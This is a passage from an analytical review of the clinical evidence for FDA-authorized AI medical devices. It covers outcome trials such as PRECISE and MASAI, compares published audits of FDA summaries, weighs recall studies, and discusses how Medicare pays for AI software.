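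The primary endpoint combined deaths, nonfatal heart attacks and invasive angiograms that found no obstructed artery. After a year, patients on the new plan had undergone far fewer of these angiograms. But deaths had not changed and nonfatal heart attacks did not differ significantly, as the investigator James Udelson explained in Cardiovascular Business' *PRECISE trial shows cardiac CT with FFR-CT significantly improves patient outcomes*. The headline's claim of improved outcomes is therefore fair only if avoiding such an angiogram counts as a patient outcome.

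The trial was also too small to settle whether the plan affected deaths and heart attacks. If 2 percent of patients on usual testing died or had a heart attack within a year, a trial of this size would have slightly less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a plan that halved that rate. Douglas and colleagues concluded that the plan made care more efficient and called for more randomized trials to verify the findings, including those on safety.

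It is hard to predict how the study's reviewers would have classified PRECISE. Their list of patient-centered outcomes includes deaths and heart attacks but not unproductive angiograms, which account for the trial's favorable result. But avoiding an unnecessary catheter in the heart's arteries clearly benefits a patient, so a reviewer could reasonably count the trial.

PRECISE is probably not one of the three. Abulibdeh and colleagues say those trials had modest sample sizes, and PRECISE had more than the 2,000 participants they recommend for future outcome trials. They may have missed it, or found it and classified it differently. Readers can check by searching Abulibdeh and colleagues' published dataset for the trial's ClinicalTrials.gov number, NCT03702244. Six of HeartFlow's seven FDA decisions came before the trial's results appeared in August 2023, so those six summaries could have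 cited only its registration.

Even if PRECISE counts, it is limited evidence about the software, because the trial tested a whole plan that included the software. Some angiograms may have been avoided because low-risk patients had their testing postponed, or because of the CT scans themselves. HeartFlow funded the trial, according to MDedge.

Researchers have studied this kind of analysis more than most AI products. In FORECAST, a randomized trial with 1,400 patients, 19 percent of those assigned to CT with selective FFR-CT had an invasive angiogram, compared with 25 percent under standard care, according to *Clinical Impact of CT-Based FFR in Everyday Cardiology*. The review that misnames PRECISE also describes PLATFORM, a study of patients whose doctors had planned an invasive angiogram. The rate of angiograms that found no obstruction was 12 percent with CT-guided care and 73 percent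 without it, while clinical outcomes and quality of life were equivalent. As in PRECISE, the software seems to spare patients a procedure without making them noticeably worse off, but nobody has shown that it helps them live longer.

### Viz.ai's stroke alert

The FDA's list includes Viz.ai's alert for blocked brain arteries twice, once for its De Novo grant in February 2018 and once for a 510(k) clearance in October 2022. The randomized trial that Sánchez describes tested this product at four stroke centers. It began in January 2021, almost three years after the De Novo grant, so the original FDA documents cannot cite it.

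For *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (2023), Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues switched on the alerts at four hospitals in the Houston area, one at a time. They chose the order at random, except that the academic hospital went last because it had many trainees to prepare. This approach, called a stepped-wedge design, let them compare patients treated before and after the switch while other hospitals were still waiting. They preferred it partly because the FDA had already cleared the software and the hospitals were reluctant to withhold it for long.

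The primary endpoint, the time from a patient's arrival to the start of clot removal, fell by about 11 minutes. Under the study's definitions, this is a process endpoint. But the researchers also recorded deaths as a safety outcome. In the comparison group, 44 of the 140 patients died (31 percent), compared with 13 of the 103 treated with the alerts on (13 percent).

If the alert caused that difference, it saved about one life for every five patients treated, which is far more than 11 minutes could plausibly achieve. The proportion of patients who regained their independence did not differ significantly. The comparison of deaths did not adjust for the hospital or for how ill the patients were. The academic hospital switched last, so it had the longest period without alerts. If it treated sicker patients than the other three hospitals, that alone would have raised deaths in the comparison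 group. Patients in the alert group also had slightly better brain scans on arrival.

These deaths are not enough reason for a hospital to buy the software, but they are a good reason to run a larger trial. A count of primary endpoints leaves them out, so a reader who knew only that this was a process trial would not suspect that it had any information about survival.

Some other published studies of the alert are less likely to appear in a trial registry. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared workflow and patient outcomes for 84 patients treated before a stroke center installed the product in July 2020 and 138 treated afterward. The study was retrospective, and one of its authors works for Viz.ai. Before-and-after comparisons like this are weak evidence for the software because,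 as Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues point out, hospitals constantly try to speed up stroke care, so treatment times might have fallen anyway.

The table compares the four trials. The numbers of entries cover FDA decisions up to 29 September 2025.

| Device | Entries on the FDA's list | Randomized trial | Main measure | Result | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartFlow's CT analysis | 7 | PRECISE, 2,103 patients | Death, heart attack or unproductive angiogram | Fewer unproductive angiograms | Patient-centered or process |
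| Viz.ai's stroke alert | 2 | Four Houston-area hospitals, 243 patients | Time to treatment | About 11 minutes faster | Process |
| Transpara | 6 | MASAI, 105,934 women | Cancers found between screenings | No worse than standard reading | Surrogate |
| Eko's heart failure tool | 1 | TRICORDER, 205 practices | New diagnoses of heart failure | No increase | Surrogate |

PRECISE is the only trial with a good case for being added to the count of three. The study's search therefore seems to have missed a much larger share of trials in general than of outcome trials, though four cases are too few to be sure.

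*AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026), a summary for clinicians from epocrates, notes that the study also undercounts validation that manufacturers ran but never disclosed. Most of that work is probably accuracy testing, because the FDA usually asks about accuracy.

### Authorizations and products

The repeat entries on the FDA's list are a problem only for some studies. Lee and Youn kept updated versions as separate records because they were studying the FDA's activity. A study of whether products help patients would ideally count each product once.

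Up to 29 September 2025, the list had nine entries for Hyperfine's Swoop scanner and 30 for versions of Aidoc's BriefCase. The Swoop entries are easy to merge because they are successive versions of one portable MRI machine. The BriefCase entries are harder to merge because some cover different conditions. If all 30 were counted as one product, a single stroke trial would look like evidence for all of them.

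The choice also affects the number of devices with trials. If PRECISE qualifies as an outcome trial that the study missed, crediting it only to the version that the patients' doctors used would raise the count from three to four, while crediting it to all seven HeartFlow entries would raise it to ten. The same question applies to Transpara, because MASAI used version 1.7 and the FDA has since cleared version 2.1.

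### Scanners and measuring tools

A trial measuring deaths or readmissions would make little sense for many of the products on the list. Of the 31 entries with decisions in September 2025, four are complete MRI or X-ray machines. Another 11 have the FDA's product code for automated image-processing software, which covers tools such as Rapid Aortic Measurements. Together they are nearly half of the month's entries, though one month may not be typical.

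A hospital uses an MRI scanner for hundreds of diagnoses. If AI makes the images slightly sharper, any effect on survival will be tiny and spread across all the patients scanned, so even an enormous trial might not detect it. Comparing the old and new images and counting the abnormalities that each method hides or reveals would be much more informative.

An exemption is harder to justify for measuring tools. Surgeons rely heavily on the width of the aorta to decide whether to repair it, so a faulty measurement could lead to an unnecessary operation or a fatal delay. But a study comparing the software's measurements with experts' should find such an error sooner than an outcome trial would.

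Other products authorized in the same month are better candidates for outcome trials. For example, Apple's Hypertension Notification Feature looks for signs of high blood pressure, but an accuracy test cannot show whether the people it notifies see a doctor and get treatment.

Abulibdeh and colleagues could not separate such cases because they did not systematically record each device's risk class, how independently it works, or how closely a doctor supervises it, which they list as a limitation. These differences matter because a radiologist can overrule software's mark on a mammogram, while IDx-DR checks the retina for diabetic damage without a specialist reading the images. One outcome trial of an independent device might be worth more than several of software whose mistakes a doctor would probably catch.

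### How much the share could change

The total also keeps growing. Mesko reports in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* that the FDA's list had 1,614 entries as of September 2026, 181 of them from that year.

The table shows the share of devices with outcome trials under different assumptions. The column with about 680 devices leaves out half of the study's total, as a rough allowance for scanners and image-processing tools. The last column uses 576 devices, one for each manufacturer Lee and Youn identified, which is certainly too few.

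| Devices with outcome trials | Current list (1,614) | Study's total (1,357) | Half of the study's total (about 680) | One product per manufacturer (576) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 30 | 1.9% | 2.2% | 4.4% | 5.2% |

If the study had missed nine out of every ten devices with outcome trials, the correct number would be 30, which is 2.2 percent of its total and about 5 percent of the smallest total. Reaching 10 percent of the 1,357 would require qualifying trials for another 133 devices. That seems very unlikely, given that Topol looked through 88 trials of medical AI in 2024 and found none with deaths as the primary endpoint. Finding a few more qualifying devices would change the 0.2 percent figure substantially, but outcome trials would still be rare.

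Many devices are also too new to have a finished outcome trial. Of the 1,430 entries that Lee and Youn analyzed, 792 (55 percent) date from 2023 to 2025. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its results on interval cancers came out in 2026. A similar trial that started the day a device was cleared in 2024 would not have those results yet.

This explains the shortage of results better than it explains the shortage of trials, because the study counted trials as soon as they were registered. It also can't explain the shortage among older devices. Lee and Youn's data include 232 authorizations from before 2020, and even if all three outcome trials belonged to that group, they would cover only 1.3 percent of it.

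### The Epic and Watson examples

Abulibdeh and colleagues give two examples of what can happen when hospitals adopt AI without good evidence. The first is a program from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to research they cite, it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients. If seven in every 100 patients had sepsis, the program would flag about two of them, along with about 16 patients who did not have it.

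The second is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Its recommendations matched doctors' decisions in 33 percent of cases in Denmark and in 12 percent of gastric cancer cases in China. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that hospitals around the world adopted Watson "after FDA clearance". They present Epic's program as an example of the risks that follow when authorized devices lack rigorous validation, though they do not claim that the FDA authorized the program.

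Neither product appears on the FDA's list among the decisions up to 29 September 2025. The list is not comprehensive, so this does not prove that the FDA never authorized them. In April 2024 the FDA authorized Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the company Prenosis, through the De Novo route. This is a further clue that the FDA had not cleared Epic's program, which Prenosis might otherwise have been able to use as a predicate. For Watson, the paper gives no submission number, and the titles of the two works it cites there concern agreement with doctors, not FDA clearance. Without better evidence, the claim that the FDA cleared Watson appears unsupported.

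Hospitals can use some medical software that the FDA has never reviewed. Under US law, certain programs that advise clinicians are not medical devices, as long as the clinician can review the basis for the advice.

If the FDA authorized neither product, the two examples are evidence of the danger of software that the FDA doesn't review, not of how well authorized devices work. A sensitivity of 33 percent is far below the 80 percent goal that Aidoc set for BriefCase, so an ordinary accuracy review might well have stopped Epic's program or forced improvements. The examples would then support extending FDA review to more software, and would support outcome trials only indirectly.

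The evidence against the two products is also the kind that Abulibdeh and colleagues consider insufficient when companies use it to support a device. Missed cases and false alerts measure accuracy. Agreement with doctors is even weaker evidence, because Danish and Chinese doctors may follow different guidelines from those the software is based on, and a recommendation that differs from theirs is not necessarily worse for the patient. Epic's results are bad enough to worry any hospital, but they come from testing the program on a hospital's own patients, which costs much less than an outcome trial.

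None of this affects the count of three, since the two examples appear only in the paper's argument and not in its data.

### The missing comparison with other devices

The study has no comparison group of devices without AI, so Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the shortage of evidence is specific to AI or common to all medical devices. They cite earlier work on weak evidence for traditional devices but give no percentage to compare with their own 2.5 or 0.2 percent.

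Many conventional devices probably lack outcome trials too, because under the 510(k) route the maker of a conventional ultrasound machine has no more need of one than the maker of an AI version. Outcome trials are more often needed for high-risk devices that require premarket approval, such as heart valves. AI software would therefore look unusually untested compared with heart valves, but might look no different from ordinary scanners.

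A fair comparison would pair each AI device with a conventional one from the same specialty, authorized by the same route in the same year, and search for NCT numbers the same way for both. The search would still miss trials, but probably in both groups, so the difference between the groups would be more reliable than either group's percentage.

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that the gap in outcome testing is a "uniquely pressing concern" for AI even if other devices share it, because the FDA has authorized so many products so quickly and doctors are using them more and more widely. By Mesko's count, only 43 of the 1,614 entries on the current list date from before 2016. This rapid growth is a reason to worry about AI devices, but it isn't evidence that makers test them less than other devices. If a matched comparison found the same lack of outcome testing in AI and non-AI devices, a rule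 only for AI would leave most of the problem in place, and the case for changing the whole 510(k) route would be stronger.

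## How earlier audits compare

Researchers have repeatedly audited the evidence behind FDA-authorized AI devices since 2021. Their results differ widely, mostly because they asked different questions and read different documents. One group found prospective testing for 28 percent of devices, while Abulibdeh and colleagues linked 2.5 percent to a registered trial.

### What the audits asked

Some audits checked whether anyone had tested a device on patient data at all. In 2024, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues at the University of North Carolina reviewed 521 authorizations from 1995 to 2022. They found no clinical validation data for 226 (43 percent), according to MedTech Dive. They defined clinical validation as a test of safety and effectiveness on real patient data.

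Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, asked a similar question about 903 devices, using the FDA's public documents. They found a clinical performance study reported for 505 devices, an explicit statement that there was none for 218, and no mention either way for the other 180. The last two groups make up 44 percent of the devices, almost exactly the North Carolina figure, so the two audits agree if an unmentioned study is counted as missing.

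A smaller audit, *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* (Lee, Jay and colleagues, 2026), found that 16 of 70 devices (22.8 percent) had no clinical testing. Makers had tested 48 on existing patient data and only six in a prospective trial.

Other audits concentrated on how makers had tested their devices. An early one, a 2021 analysis by Wu and colleagues, covered 130 devices. Makers had evaluated 126 of them only on data collected before the device was in use, and 93 had no public report of testing at more than one site, according to PharmaNewsIntelligence's *Medical AI Device Evaluation Process Could Mask Vulnerabilities*. None of the 54 devices it called high-risk had a prospective study. Wu's group presumably used its own risk rating rather than the FDA's class III, since 512 of the 521 authorizations in the North Carolina audit were for class II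 devices, according to AuntMinnie's *Commercial AI devices lack clinical validation, study finds*.

*Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* (Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, February 2026) reviewed 1,016 devices and found any reference to prospective validation for fewer than 20 percent of them.

*FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) reviewed the public documents for 717 radiology devices and found prospective testing for 33, clinical testing for 208, and testing with a human operator for 56. Only six devices had all three. People usually defend lighter rules for imaging software by saying that a doctor can overrule it, so the figure of 56 deserves more attention than it has had. For the other 92 percent of devices, the documents contain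 no test of the software and a doctor working together.

Only two of the audits counted patient outcomes, the 2026 census by Abulibdeh and colleagues and the audit by Lin and colleagues. Lin and colleagues found that six of 691 devices had a reported randomized trial and three had reported patient outcomes.

Further audits from 2026 are harder to compare with these. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) compared 519 FDA summaries with FUTURE-AI, a framework for trustworthy medical AI that covers areas such as fairness, robustness and usability, and found substantial gaps in the summaries in every area. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of software that analyzes plaque in the heart's arteries, cites an audit of 277 devices with uses in cardiology, of which only 3.2 percent (about nine) had support from high-quality trials. *FDA-authorized oncology artificial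 intelligence and machine learning devices and their clinical evidence* audited cancer devices. In *Cancer AI Got FDA-Cleared. Now Comes the Evidence Check* (2026), Biomedical Observer welcomed that audit as a needed reality check.

| Audit | Year | Devices | Source | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 2021 | 130 | FDA summaries | 126 tested only on retrospective data |
| Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues | 2024 | 521 | Published validation data | 226 with none, 144 retrospective, 148 prospective (22 of them randomized) |
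| Windecker and colleagues | 2025 | 903 | FDA web pages and summaries | 505 with a clinical performance study |
| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | 691 | FDA summaries, plus a search for papers | 6 with a randomized trial, 3 with patient outcomes |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 2025 | 717, all in radiology | FDA summaries | 33 tested prospectively, 208 tested clinically |
| Lee and colleagues (orthopedics) | 2026 | 70 | FDA summaries | 16 with no clinical testing, 6 with a prospective trial |
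| Loganathan and colleagues | 2026 | 1,016 | FDA list and summaries | Fewer than 20% with prospective validation |
| *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* | 2026 | 519 | FDA summaries | Gaps in every part of the framework |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 2026 | 1,357 | Trial numbers in FDA summaries, then the registry | 34 with a registered trial, 3 with patient outcomes |

### Summaries, papers and registry entries

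An audit of FDA summaries misses trials that begin after clearance. The 2026 census misses them too, because it took its trial numbers from those summaries. If the summary for HeartSift, the hypothetical heart failure program, described only a test on stored ECGs, such an audit would class the program as retrospectively tested, regardless of any later trial. A search of medical journals might find a later trial once its results were published.

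Abulibdeh and colleagues report peer-reviewed publications for 12 of 1,357 devices, or 0.9 percent. Lin and colleagues found peer-reviewed research on 272 of 691 devices, or 39 percent, and 24 of these had ten or more publications. The longer list should include nearly all the devices on the shorter one, so the number with published research can't have fallen from 272 to 12.

The two teams counted different papers. Lin and colleagues searched MEDLINE and Web of Science for each device by its name, maker or associated institutions, and accepted any paper that analyzed the device's performance. The 2026 study counted only devices with a paper linked to one of the 34 registered trials, which gave 12 devices, or 0.9 percent. A hospital that mistook this figure for the share of devices with any published research might not look for any, even though it would have had roughly a 40 percent chance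 of finding some for a device authorized up to mid-2023. Much of that research would probably be about accuracy.

Teams that read the same kind of document can also disagree. At least 294 of the 692 radiology devices in Windecker and colleagues' audit must have had a clinical performance study, even if all 211 of the other devices had one. Sivakumar and colleagues found clinical testing for only 208 of 717 radiology devices over nearly the same period, so the two teams must have defined clinical testing differently. Their totals also differ. Sivakumar and colleagues started from 950 authorizations up to June 2024, while Windecker and colleagues counted 903 up to the end of August.

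In Windecker and colleagues' audit, 505 devices had a study, but the summaries for 259 of them didn't state its design. Of the other 246, 41 had a prospective study without randomization and 12 had a randomized one. Those 53 devices make up 6 percent of all 903 in the audit. If the 259 undescribed studies were prospective as often as the described ones, the share would be about 12 percent. It could be lower than that, since a company with a prospective study has good reason to mention it.

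Human judgment adds some noise as well. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* repeated the coding of Wu's 130 devices with a language model. The model agreed with the original reviewers 97 percent of the time on whether a study was prospective. It identified every device the reviewers had called prospective, so the roughly four disagreements must all be devices that only the model classified that way. That would make about eight prospectively tested devices instead of four. When people coded a further sample of 78 devices, they agreed with each other 91 percent of the time. An error rate like that hardly matters for a finding of 43 percent, but it could easily double or halve a count of three or four.

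Audits also assign devices to specialties differently. The cardiology audit found 277 devices with uses in cardiology among the 1,016 on the FDA's list. Loganathan and colleagues used the FDA's own specialty labels and counted 100 cardiovascular devices in a list of the same size. This is one reason the cardiology audit's 3.2 percent and the 2026 census's 9.5 percent can both be correct for heart devices.

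### 148 prospective tests and 34 registered trials

The sharpest contrast is with the North Carolina group, which counted 148 of 521 devices (28 percent) as prospectively validated, whereas Abulibdeh and colleagues linked 34 of 1,357 (2.5 percent) to registered trials.

The growth of the FDA's list explains only part of the gap. Even if no device authorized after 2022 had been tested prospectively, that growth would have lowered the share of prospectively tested devices only from 28 to about 11 percent. The number of such devices should not have fallen, because the 2026 list should contain nearly all of the earlier 521. Yet at least 114 devices that the North Carolina group counted as prospectively validated are missing from the 34.

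Many of them are probably missing because the earlier audit defined "prospective" very broadly, to include any test in patient care and any test on data collected after the study began. Chouffani El Fassi told MedTech Dive that if a doctor used an AI-assisted ultrasound probe on a patient and rated its usefulness from 1 to 5, the group would count that as a prospective study. He sensibly counted such ratings because a doctor who struggles with a bad interface will give a low score, and no test on stored images would reveal the problem. At Duke University, he had seen cardiologists try an algorithm that detects decompensation, a worsening of heart failure, and note whether they agreed with it. The team learned that the interface needed work.

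A rating from 1 to 5 is useful to the developer, but few companies seem likely to enter such an exercise in a public trial registry. Even a registered study would count toward the 34 only if the maker had cited it in the FDA summary.

Suppose HeartSift's maker recruited 60 patients at one clinic before clearance, took their ECGs and asked cardiologists whether they agreed with the software. The North Carolina group would count HeartSift among its 148. If the maker didn't register the study, Abulibdeh and colleagues would count it among the 1,323 devices without a trial. Both would be correct by their own definitions, but neither count would show whether HeartSift prevents readmissions.

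The figure of 148 is more relevant to a hospital that wants to know whether doctors tried a product on patients before it went on sale. The registry count is better for judging openness, because outsiders can compare a registered trial's published results with its original plan. Neither number can substitute for a count of devices tested on patient outcomes.

The radiology figures are consistent with this. Sivakumar and colleagues found 33 prospectively tested radiology devices in FDA summaries up to June 2024. Abulibdeh and colleagues found three radiology devices with a registered trial, on a list that ended 18 months later. At least 30 of the 33 therefore had some prospective testing that the 2026 search did not link to a registered trial.

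The audits also can't be used to measure change over time, because they defined prospective evidence differently. Four of Wu's 130 devices (3 percent) had such evidence in 2021, and 28 percent of the North Carolina group's devices did in 2024. Wu's group used a much narrower definition, counting an evaluation as prospective only if it took place while the device was in use.

Counts of randomized trials also vary, even though the term has a fairly strict meaning. The North Carolina group counted 22 devices with randomized trials, Lin and colleagues found six on a longer list, and Windecker and colleagues found 12 on a still longer one. So at least 16 of the 22 devices do not appear in Lin and colleagues' data as having randomized trials. Some are probably missing because 323 of the 691 summaries did not report a study design.

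### Two counts of three

Lin and colleagues and Abulibdeh and colleagues each counted three devices tested on patient outcomes. The match doesn't confirm the first count, nor does it show that nobody tested another device on patient outcomes between 2023 and 2025.

Lin and colleagues looked for patient outcomes anywhere among the results in a device's FDA summary, and gave vital signs and overall survival as examples. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked at the primary endpoint in a trial's registry entry, and their rules would normally classify a vital sign such as blood pressure as a surrogate. A device whose summary reported patients' heart rates could therefore be counted by Lin and colleagues but not by Abulibdeh and colleagues. Abulibdeh and colleagues would count a device whose registered trial had readmissions as its primary endpoint, but Lin and colleagues might not if the FDA summary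 gave no readmission results.

The two audits each found three devices, but some or all of them may be the same, so the combined total is between three and six. Both teams published their datasets, so readers could compare them to check for overlap. Three devices are 0.4 percent of the 691 that Lin and colleagues examined and 0.2 percent of the 1,357 in the later audit.

### Where the audits agree

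Every audit that looked at study timing found that a minority of devices had been tested prospectively. The highest figure, 28 percent, comes from the North Carolina audit, which used a generous definition. The orthopedics audit found 9 percent, and Windecker and colleagues' count of studies with a stated design gives 6 percent. Randomized trials were rarer, and even the count of 22 was only 4 percent of the devices in that audit.

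The audits also found that public documents leave out basic facts. Lin and colleagues found the number of testing sites for 18 percent of devices and the demographic makeup of the test group for under 5 percent. Windecker and colleagues found results by sex for 29 percent of the devices that had a clinical study, and by age for 23 percent. A doctor usually can't learn from these records whether a device works equally well for older women.

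Most of these audits read the same FDA summaries for overlapping sets of devices, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. If makers routinely run good studies and leave them out of their summaries, all the audits that rely on the summaries will miss them. Lin and colleagues' search for papers is the most useful outside check, and it found a good deal of research that the FDA's files would not have revealed. Only two audits support the finding that outcome evidence is rare, and both started from FDA documents. Topol's separate search of published trials found none designed around deaths, which makes that finding more believable.

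The audits' findings differ more on whether the evidence is improving. In orthopedics, the share of new devices without clinical testing fell from 62 percent in 2017–2019 to 18 percent in 2022–2024, and four of the six devices with prospective trials were cleared in 2024. The 62 percent figure comes from only about nine devices. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* found limited improvement over time and no meaningful differences between specialties, but it graded how fully summaries covered a long list of topics, and that coverage can stay poor while testing improves.

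Lin and colleagues found that devices cleared from 2021 onward were more likely than older ones to report an assessment of demographic bias (19 percent versus 3 percent), but less likely to report the results of a safety assessment (13 percent versus 37 percent). The newer devices were also less likely to have a published paper, though researchers had had less time to write one.

### Recalls and missing validation

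Branden Lee, the lead author of the orthopedic audit, had earlier led a study of whether untested devices have more problems once they are on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published by Lee, Kramer and colleagues in August 2025, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database. In a recall, a company corrects or withdraws a product that is already on the market. Sixty of the devices (6.3 percent) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events.

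Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the events, and delays or loss of function accounted for another 44. Companies began 79 of the recalls within a year of clearance, a share about twice that reported for 510(k) devices overall.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020. The confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 4.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If 4 percent of validated devices were recalled, about 10 percent of the others would be. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the study's recall rate as one of the tangible consequences of the evidence gap, but that assumes the missing validation led to the recalls.

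The most obvious alternative explanation is hardware. In Windecker and colleagues' data, companies recalled 29 of 239 products that combine software with a physical device (12 percent) and 14 of 664 software-only products (2 percent). A scanner can fail for many reasons unrelated to its AI. Lin and colleagues' list of recalls includes low battery life, a faulty locking mechanism and lubricating grease that left marks on head images. Makers of such machines often rely on bench tests, so a scanner recalled for a hardware fault could easily count as a recalled device without clinical validation.

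Hardware could account for a large part of the association between missing validation and recalls, but perhaps not all of it. As a rough calculation, if clinical validation had no effect on recalls, and 70 percent of the products with hardware lacked it compared with 35 percent of the software, devices without validation would still have about 1.8 times the odds of a recall at the recall rates in Windecker and colleagues' data. To reach the full 2.8 times, about 90 percent of the hardware products would have to lack validation. The adjustment for specialty may already have removed some of the effect of hardware.

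The orthopedic devices fit this explanation. None of the 70 had been recalled, even though 16 had no clinical testing. They all analyze X-rays or other images, and many are software alone. A group of 70 would have no recalls only about one time in a hundred at the overall rate of 6.3 percent, but more than one time in five at the rate for software alone. Private companies make most of these devices, which could matter just as much.

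In the recall study, publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Their odds of a recall were 5.9 times those of other manufacturers, a much stronger association than the one with missing validation. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead companies to launch devices too soon. But a large company may also sell to more hospitals, so more people could notice a fault, and have a bigger department for reporting problems to the FDA. If so, a low recall rate would partly reflect faults that went unnoticed or unreported.

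Poor management could also produce the association. A company that skips clinical testing may also write careless code, and requiring it to run a trial would not necessarily fix the code. The study also relied on public reports of validation, so its "no validation" group may include companies that tested their devices but didn't publish the results.

Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found a similar pattern in 903 devices, where missing information on clinical studies was again associated with a higher chance of recall. This makes a chance result less likely, but the two analyses cover largely the same devices and could share the same confounding. They also estimated that devices with problems of incorrect use had 3.3 times the hazard of recall (the rate at which recalls occur over time), though the interval of 0.97 to 10.71 just includes no difference. If the link is real, it supports testing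 devices with the people who will use them.

The recall study gives much less support to outcome trials specifically. It compared devices that had some clinical validation with devices that had none, and a device counted as validated even if it had only been tested on a few hundred old images. Recalled devices with prospective validation averaged 2.0 recalls each, those with retrospective validation averaged 1.9, and those with none averaged 3.4.

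## Whether outcome trials should be required

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that regulators and insurers should make companies show that their AI devices help patients. They don't set the argument out in one place, but it comes down to this:

1. Hospitals, investors and insurers treat FDA clearance as a sign that a device helps patients.
2. Clearance rests mostly on accuracy, and nobody can infer a benefit from accuracy alone.
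3. Companies will not run outcome trials unless someone makes them.
4. Regulators and payers should therefore require such trials.

There is limited evidence that people mistake clearance for benefit. The paper includes no survey of what doctors or hospital buyers think clearance means. There are some signs of confusion, such as the FDA's 2022 reminder that stroke alerts do not diagnose patients. But professionals also judge authorized products for themselves, as the American Gastroenterological Association did when it declined to recommend AI for colonoscopy. A sentence on the label saying that nobody has tested the device on patient outcomes could correct misunderstanding and would cost much less than a trial, but it would produce no evidence about those outcomes. A hospital that understands clearance perfectly still can't find out whether a stroke alert prevents disability.

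The claim about accuracy has much better support, including the stethoscopes that British doctors seldom used and the tiny growths that colonoscopy software adds to the count. But it has exceptions. Software that detects diabetic retinopathy leads to treatments already known to work, so a rule covering every device would require some unnecessary trials.

Three of the 1,357 devices were tested on patient outcomes, which suggests that companies rarely run outcome trials, but some do so without being required to. HeartFlow, for example, paid for PRECISE, a trial whose primary endpoint included deaths and heart attacks.

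Even if the first three claims are right, they don't by themselves justify requiring outcome trials. A mandate could keep useful software off the market or drive out small companies, and there may be cheaper ways to get the same evidence. The case for a mandate therefore depends on why companies avoid these trials and how much a required trial could show.

### Why companies avoid outcome trials

Abulibdeh and colleagues name several barriers and concede that they have not measured which matters most. One barrier is how investors value AI start-ups. These companies raise money in short cycles, and Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that their value depends far more on FDA clearance than on evidence of clinical benefit. This is plausible, since a company can announce a clearance as a success, while an outcome trial may take years and produce a bad result. But they give no figures for how much either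 adds to a company's value.

Trials are also hard to run. The company has to fit its software into the daily work of several hospitals, connect it to different record systems and train the staff. The hospitals may also define the same outcome differently. The leader of the British stethoscope trial gave poor integration with health records as one reason for the device's low use. The paper doesn't estimate what a trial would cost.

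Software updates can also leave a trial's results out of date, as happened with the version of Transpara that MASAI tested. A partial solution is to let the company update its software during the trial, as it would in ordinary use. The result would combine the effects of better and worse versions, but hospitals that buy the product get the updates too.

Another problem, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that competitors share the benefit of a good result. If Viz.ai proved at its own expense that stroke alerts prevent disability, hospitals might reasonably assume that Aidoc's alert does the same and buy whichever is cheaper. A bad result would hurt Viz.ai first. This is probably the best economic argument for requiring trials, because a rule that applies to every company removes the advantage of waiting for a competitor to pay for one.

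### How Medicare pays for AI

The remaining barrier is payment. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that insurers cover FDA-cleared devices regardless of outcome evidence, so clearance brings in revenue whether or not patients benefit. The obvious place to check this is Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, is the country's largest payer, according to *To pay or not to pay for artificial intelligence applications in radiology*. That article sets out three payment systems:

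| Setting | Ordinary payment | Possible extra payment for AI | Must the product improve on existing care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay | One sum for the whole stay | Temporary add-on for new technology | Yes, with an exemption that CMS is now ending |
| Hospital outpatient visit | A rate for each group of similar services | Separate rate for new technology | No |
| Doctor's office | A fee for each service | New billing code | No |

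The outpatient and office payment systems require a service to be medically reasonable and necessary, but that is a much weaker standard than showing that patients do better with it than without it. The paper's claim that payment seldom depends on outcomes is therefore correct.

They are wrong, however, if they mean that clearance usually brings payment. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, counted 47 outpatient billing codes for this kind of software. Medicare always pays separately for 32 of them, pays for another five only when the patient receives no other payable service, and never pays separately for the other ten. One code can cover several competing products, but even at five per code, the 32 codes would cover only 160 products, while the FDA's list has more than 1,600 entries. For most AI devices, then, the hospital gets nothing extra from Medicare and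 pays for the software out of its own budget. A company selling to that hospital has more reason to show that its software saves radiologists time than that it reduces deaths.

*Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* distinguishes permanent billing codes from temporary ones, which let doctors record that they used a product but do not ensure payment. By 2024 only two machine-learning products had permanent codes, according to *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence*. One was for retinal imaging with automated analysis and the other for the kind of coronary CT analysis that HeartFlow sells. Both are among the better-studied uses of medical AI. Good evidence may have helped these products get their codes, or the prospect of payment may have encouraged the research, but two cases are too few to tell which.

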